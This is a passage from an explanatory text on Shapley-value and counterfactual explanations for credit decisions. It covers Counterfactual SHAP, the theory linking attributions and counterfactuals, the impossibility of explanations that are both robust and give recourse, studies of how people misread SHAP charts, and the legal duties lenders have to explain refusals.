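Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, give two reasons why ordinary Shapley values don't tell people how to change an outcome. The comparison group is arbitrary, and an attribution doesn't show whether a feature needs to go up or down. Two applicants can have nearly the same attributions even though one needs to raise a feature and the other needs to lower it. The paper narrows the comparison group to cases that are close to the applicant's but received the other decision.

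Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, addresses both. In its basic version it searches the training data for the 100 nearest cases with the opposite decision, measuring distance in percentiles so that incomes and ages are comparable. It uses these cases as the references for marginal Shapley values, then adds an arrow for each feature, pointing up if the references' average value is higher than the applicant's and down if it is lower. If the accepted applicants nearest to the credit applicant have an average income of 0.75, her income receives 10 · (0.5 − 0.75) = −2.5 points and an upward arrow. She could use this advice, and the 2.5 points are close to the 2 she lacks.

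To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated how people might act on an explanation. A simulated applicant changes only the few features that contribute most to the refusal, moving them in the direction of the arrows. In the main test, the proportions between the changes are random, because people differ in what they find easy to change. The applicant keeps changing the features in these proportions until the decision flips. An explanation is better if the total distance moved, measured in percentiles, is shorter.

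The researchers ran this on up to 4,000 refused cases from each of three datasets, using models built from decision trees. The strongest rival was SHAP with everyone who got the other decision as the comparison group. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a cheaper flip, minus the percentage in which it led to a costlier one:

| Features changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
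|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| LendingClub | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

These figures are more mixed than Albini and colleagues' summary, which reports a win on all three datasets. On both credit datasets, the method loses when the applicant changes only the top feature, as a person given one piece of advice probably would. The gains elsewhere are modest. Without ties, a difference of 6.4 would mean winning about 53 cases in 100.

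The number of neighbours also matters. With a single neighbour, the method did worse than the same competing method by 31.7 points on the home equity data when five features could change. With 1,000 neighbours, it did worse by 37.0 points on the wine data. The best number was between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset.

The comparison also varies both the attributions and the direction in which each feature is changed. Counterfactual SHAP gives each applicant their own set of directions. The other methods don't provide directions, so Albini and colleagues gave them one set for all applicants, based on how each feature correlates with the outcome in the training data. Some of the gain may therefore come from the directions rather than the new attributions.

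No real applicants took part, and Albini and colleagues say they cannot predict how people would respond. Their simulated applicants change the chosen features directly, and changing one feature does not affect the others. The tests also set no limits on which features a person can change. Someone who follows the arrows is therefore still only changing the model's inputs. The researchers leave causal structure to future work.

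### When attributions and counterfactual explanations agree

The nearby accepted cases can themselves serve as counterfactual explanations, such as "with an income of 0.7, you would have got the loan". Some researchers turn a set of such explanations into importance scores by counting how often each feature has to change. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that these counts can coincide with Shapley values, under three conditions:

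- The Shapley values explain the yes-or-no decision, not the score behind it.
- Each counterfactual has one unit of credit, which it divides equally among the features it changes.
- Each counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any of the changed features to its original value, alone or with others, brings back the original decision.

Suppose a refused applicant would get a loan if c features changed together, but not if any one of them kept its real value. Starting from the accepted version, we restore her real values one feature at a time, in random order. Restoring the first of the c features flips the decision back to a refusal, so that feature receives the whole unit of credit. Each of the c features is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/c, which is also its share of the count.

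Without the third condition, the two measures can differ widely. In one example from the paper, six features are all 1, and the decision holds if feature 1 is 1 and either feature 2 is 1 or features 3 and 4 are both 1. A counterfactual sets the first five features to 0. Counting assigns 1/5 to each of the five. The Shapley values are 7/12 for feature 1, 3/12 for feature 2, 1/12 each for features 3 and 4, and 0 for feature 5, which the decision rule doesn't use. A maximally sparse counterfactual would have changed only feature 1, only features 2 and 3, or only features 2 and 4.

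The theorem's conditions are restrictive in practice. Albini and colleagues compared feature rankings before and after requiring sparsity on home equity, LendingClub and census data. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley-based explanations and from 0.03 to 0.77 for the counts. So the theorem does not justify reading ordinary SHAP values, which explain a score against a broad population, as counterfactual explanations.

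It also shows that converting a counterfactual into numbers loses most of its information. Suppose an applicant must both raise her income and reduce her debt to get a loan. Each feature receives a score of 1/2. She might take this to mean that changing one of them would get her halfway to approval, but she would still be refused. The scores also omit the income and debt levels she would need, which the counterfactual includes.

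### Advice that has to jump

The arrows in Albini and colleagues' 2022 method can mislead because they compare the applicant with an average of her neighbours. If half of the nearby accepted cases have higher values than hers and half have lower ones, the average may be close to her own value, and the arrow may vanish or point either way by chance. The average therefore doesn't show that she could be accepted by moving in either direction.

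Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can avoid this kind of problem for every model. They treat the attributions as a direction in which to change the input, and define two desirable properties. A method provides recourse if, whenever a person can get a good enough result by changing their input by a limited amount, the attributions point towards such a result. It is robust if a small change in the input never causes a sudden jump in the attributions, so that similar people receive similar advice. For any reasonable way of measuring what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

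The idea of the proof can be shown with one feature and the model f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. For x below −0.25, only a move to the left gains enough, so the attribution must be negative. For x above 0.25, only a move to the right gains enough, so it must be positive. In between, both directions work. A continuous attribution must pass through zero somewhere in this middle range, and at that point it does not indicate a direction, even though either would work.

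Fokkema and colleagues also test real methods on a program that accepts a profile picture if the brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. For one rejected picture, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value. Darkening the whole picture evenly would not change the difference in brightness, so the explanation did not show how to get the picture accepted, although darkening only the background would have worked.

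Despite the theorem, recourse and robustness are compatible for some models. For a linear model, the slope always points towards a higher score and never jumps. More generally, if the model is continuous and every input between two accepted inputs is also accepted, the step to the nearest accepted input provides recourse and changes without jumps. But Fokkema and colleagues point out that adding one squared feature to a linear model can bring the conflict back. They suggest giving people all the directions that work instead of one, and say that recourse should come before robustness where a choice is necessary.

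Marginal Shapley values fail to provide recourse even where the theorem allows it. The lender's formula, 10 · X₂, is linear, and the score rises with income for every applicant. The sign of the attribution, however, depends on whether the applicant's income is above or below average. At an income of −0.5, the attribution is −5, and an applicant who followed its sign would earn less and lower their score. Reversing the sign would help this applicant, but the first applicant, whose attribution is +5, would then earn less by following the reversed sign.

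### How people read the numbers

People nevertheless treat such values as advice on what to change. Sarpong and Commey list misreadings that they say have appeared in published applied papers, including the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. If that were true, the first credit applicant would gain 5 points from one more unit of income, but the real gain is 10. In a linear model, the claim is correct only if the person's value for the feature is exactly one unit above the average, or if the feature has no effect on the prediction.

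*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports that even data scientists widely misused interpretability tools in a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw four kinds of explanation, including a chart of how important each feature was to a medical model overall. The chart did not show Shapley values, but it looked much like one that does. Participants judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer. For the chart, 68 percent were right about a statement that could be judged true or false from it. They also judged statements that could not be inferred from the chart, such as that raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk.

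Counterfactual explanations did best of the four on questions of this second kind, at 39 percent, and the importance chart did significantly worse. People who misread the chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits, so an explanation that is easy to read may make readers less cautious.

In a 2026 study, Xuan and colleagues used SHAP on home equity credit data, which they presented as applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. All nine correctly read which features had the biggest impact and whether each raised or lowered the score. But four also took the sign and size of an attribution to show what would happen if the feature changed. One thought that because three features had negative contributions, the applicant's values for them were too low and ought to go up.

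This inference is correct if the score rises steadily with the feature, because a negative marginal attribution then means that the value is too low. But if the score falls as the feature rises, as it does with debt, the same negative number means that the value is too high, and raising it would lower the score further. The participant was unknowingly relying on knowledge about the model that the chart did not contain.

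Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP explanations. After studying explanations for two applicants, participants answered ten questions about two new applicants. Six of the questions could not be answered from the explanation. These were about whether the score would rise if a feature increased, which single change would bring it to 50, and whether a pattern held for all applicants. Participants could answer "cannot tell from this explanation" to any question.

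| Help during the study phase | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| A short note only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| A chatbot that explained the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| A chatbot that also showed a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The 28.7 percent covers all three kinds of unanswerable question, not just what-if questions. People taking a test may also be reluctant to say that they cannot tell. The improvement of 37 percentage points with the fuller chatbot looks like better understanding rather than a habit of choosing that option more often, because participants with a chatbot also became more accurate on answerable questions, where such a habit should have led to more errors. The test followed directly, so the better understanding may have lasted only a few minutes.

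In the interviews, giving participants more explanations was not enough to correct misreadings. Participants who saw SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if curves side by side tended to pick a favourite and read the others as confirming it. A chatbot that answered questions without saying why the first explanation could not answer them left many misreadings in place. In the experiment, it helped to tell participants what the attribution does not show and then give them an explanation that does show it.

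In the chatbots' records, more than three quarters of the questions participants typed went beyond the explanation on their screen. Among those who saw SHAP values, the most common such question was what the applicant should do.

### What the law asks a lender to say

Legal duties to explain decisions differ in a similar way. In 2019, Merrick and Taly noted that some researchers thought Shapley values might be the only method to satisfy the "right to an explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The EU Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in Case C-203/22 instead concerns telling people how different data would have changed an automated result. This is a what-if question about the program, and a lender can answer it by running the program on the different data. Attributions would give the answer only for a model known to be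 additive, and only with further information, such as the attributions for a second case.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to state the principal reasons. Albini and colleagues (2022) describe this as a duty to name the key factors that contributed to the decision, which sounds much more like an attribution. In their 2023 paper, they cite an argument that counterfactual explanations do not meet the requirement, because a way to reverse a decision need not identify the main reasons for it. Knowing the main reason also need not show the applicant how to reverse the decision. A short credit history may be the main reason for a refusal even if the applicant can do nothing about it this year and could get the loan by asking for less money.

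To name the principal reasons, a lender still has to choose a method and a comparison group. If the first applicant's lender compared her with all applicants, it would credit her with 4 points for education and 1 for income using conditional values, or 5 for income using marginal values. Neither method gives a negative contribution, so neither gives a reason for refusing her. Her income becomes the reason only if the lender compares her with people who got the loan, or with the score needed to get it.

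In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires of such explanations, experts were unsure about SHAP charts. Some found them helpful for understanding the model, while two thought they might mislead. They considered the charts partly suitable for contesting a decision, since a customer would at least know where to inquire further. One remarked that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". The refused applicant could simply ask the lender for the lowest income at which the program would have approved her.
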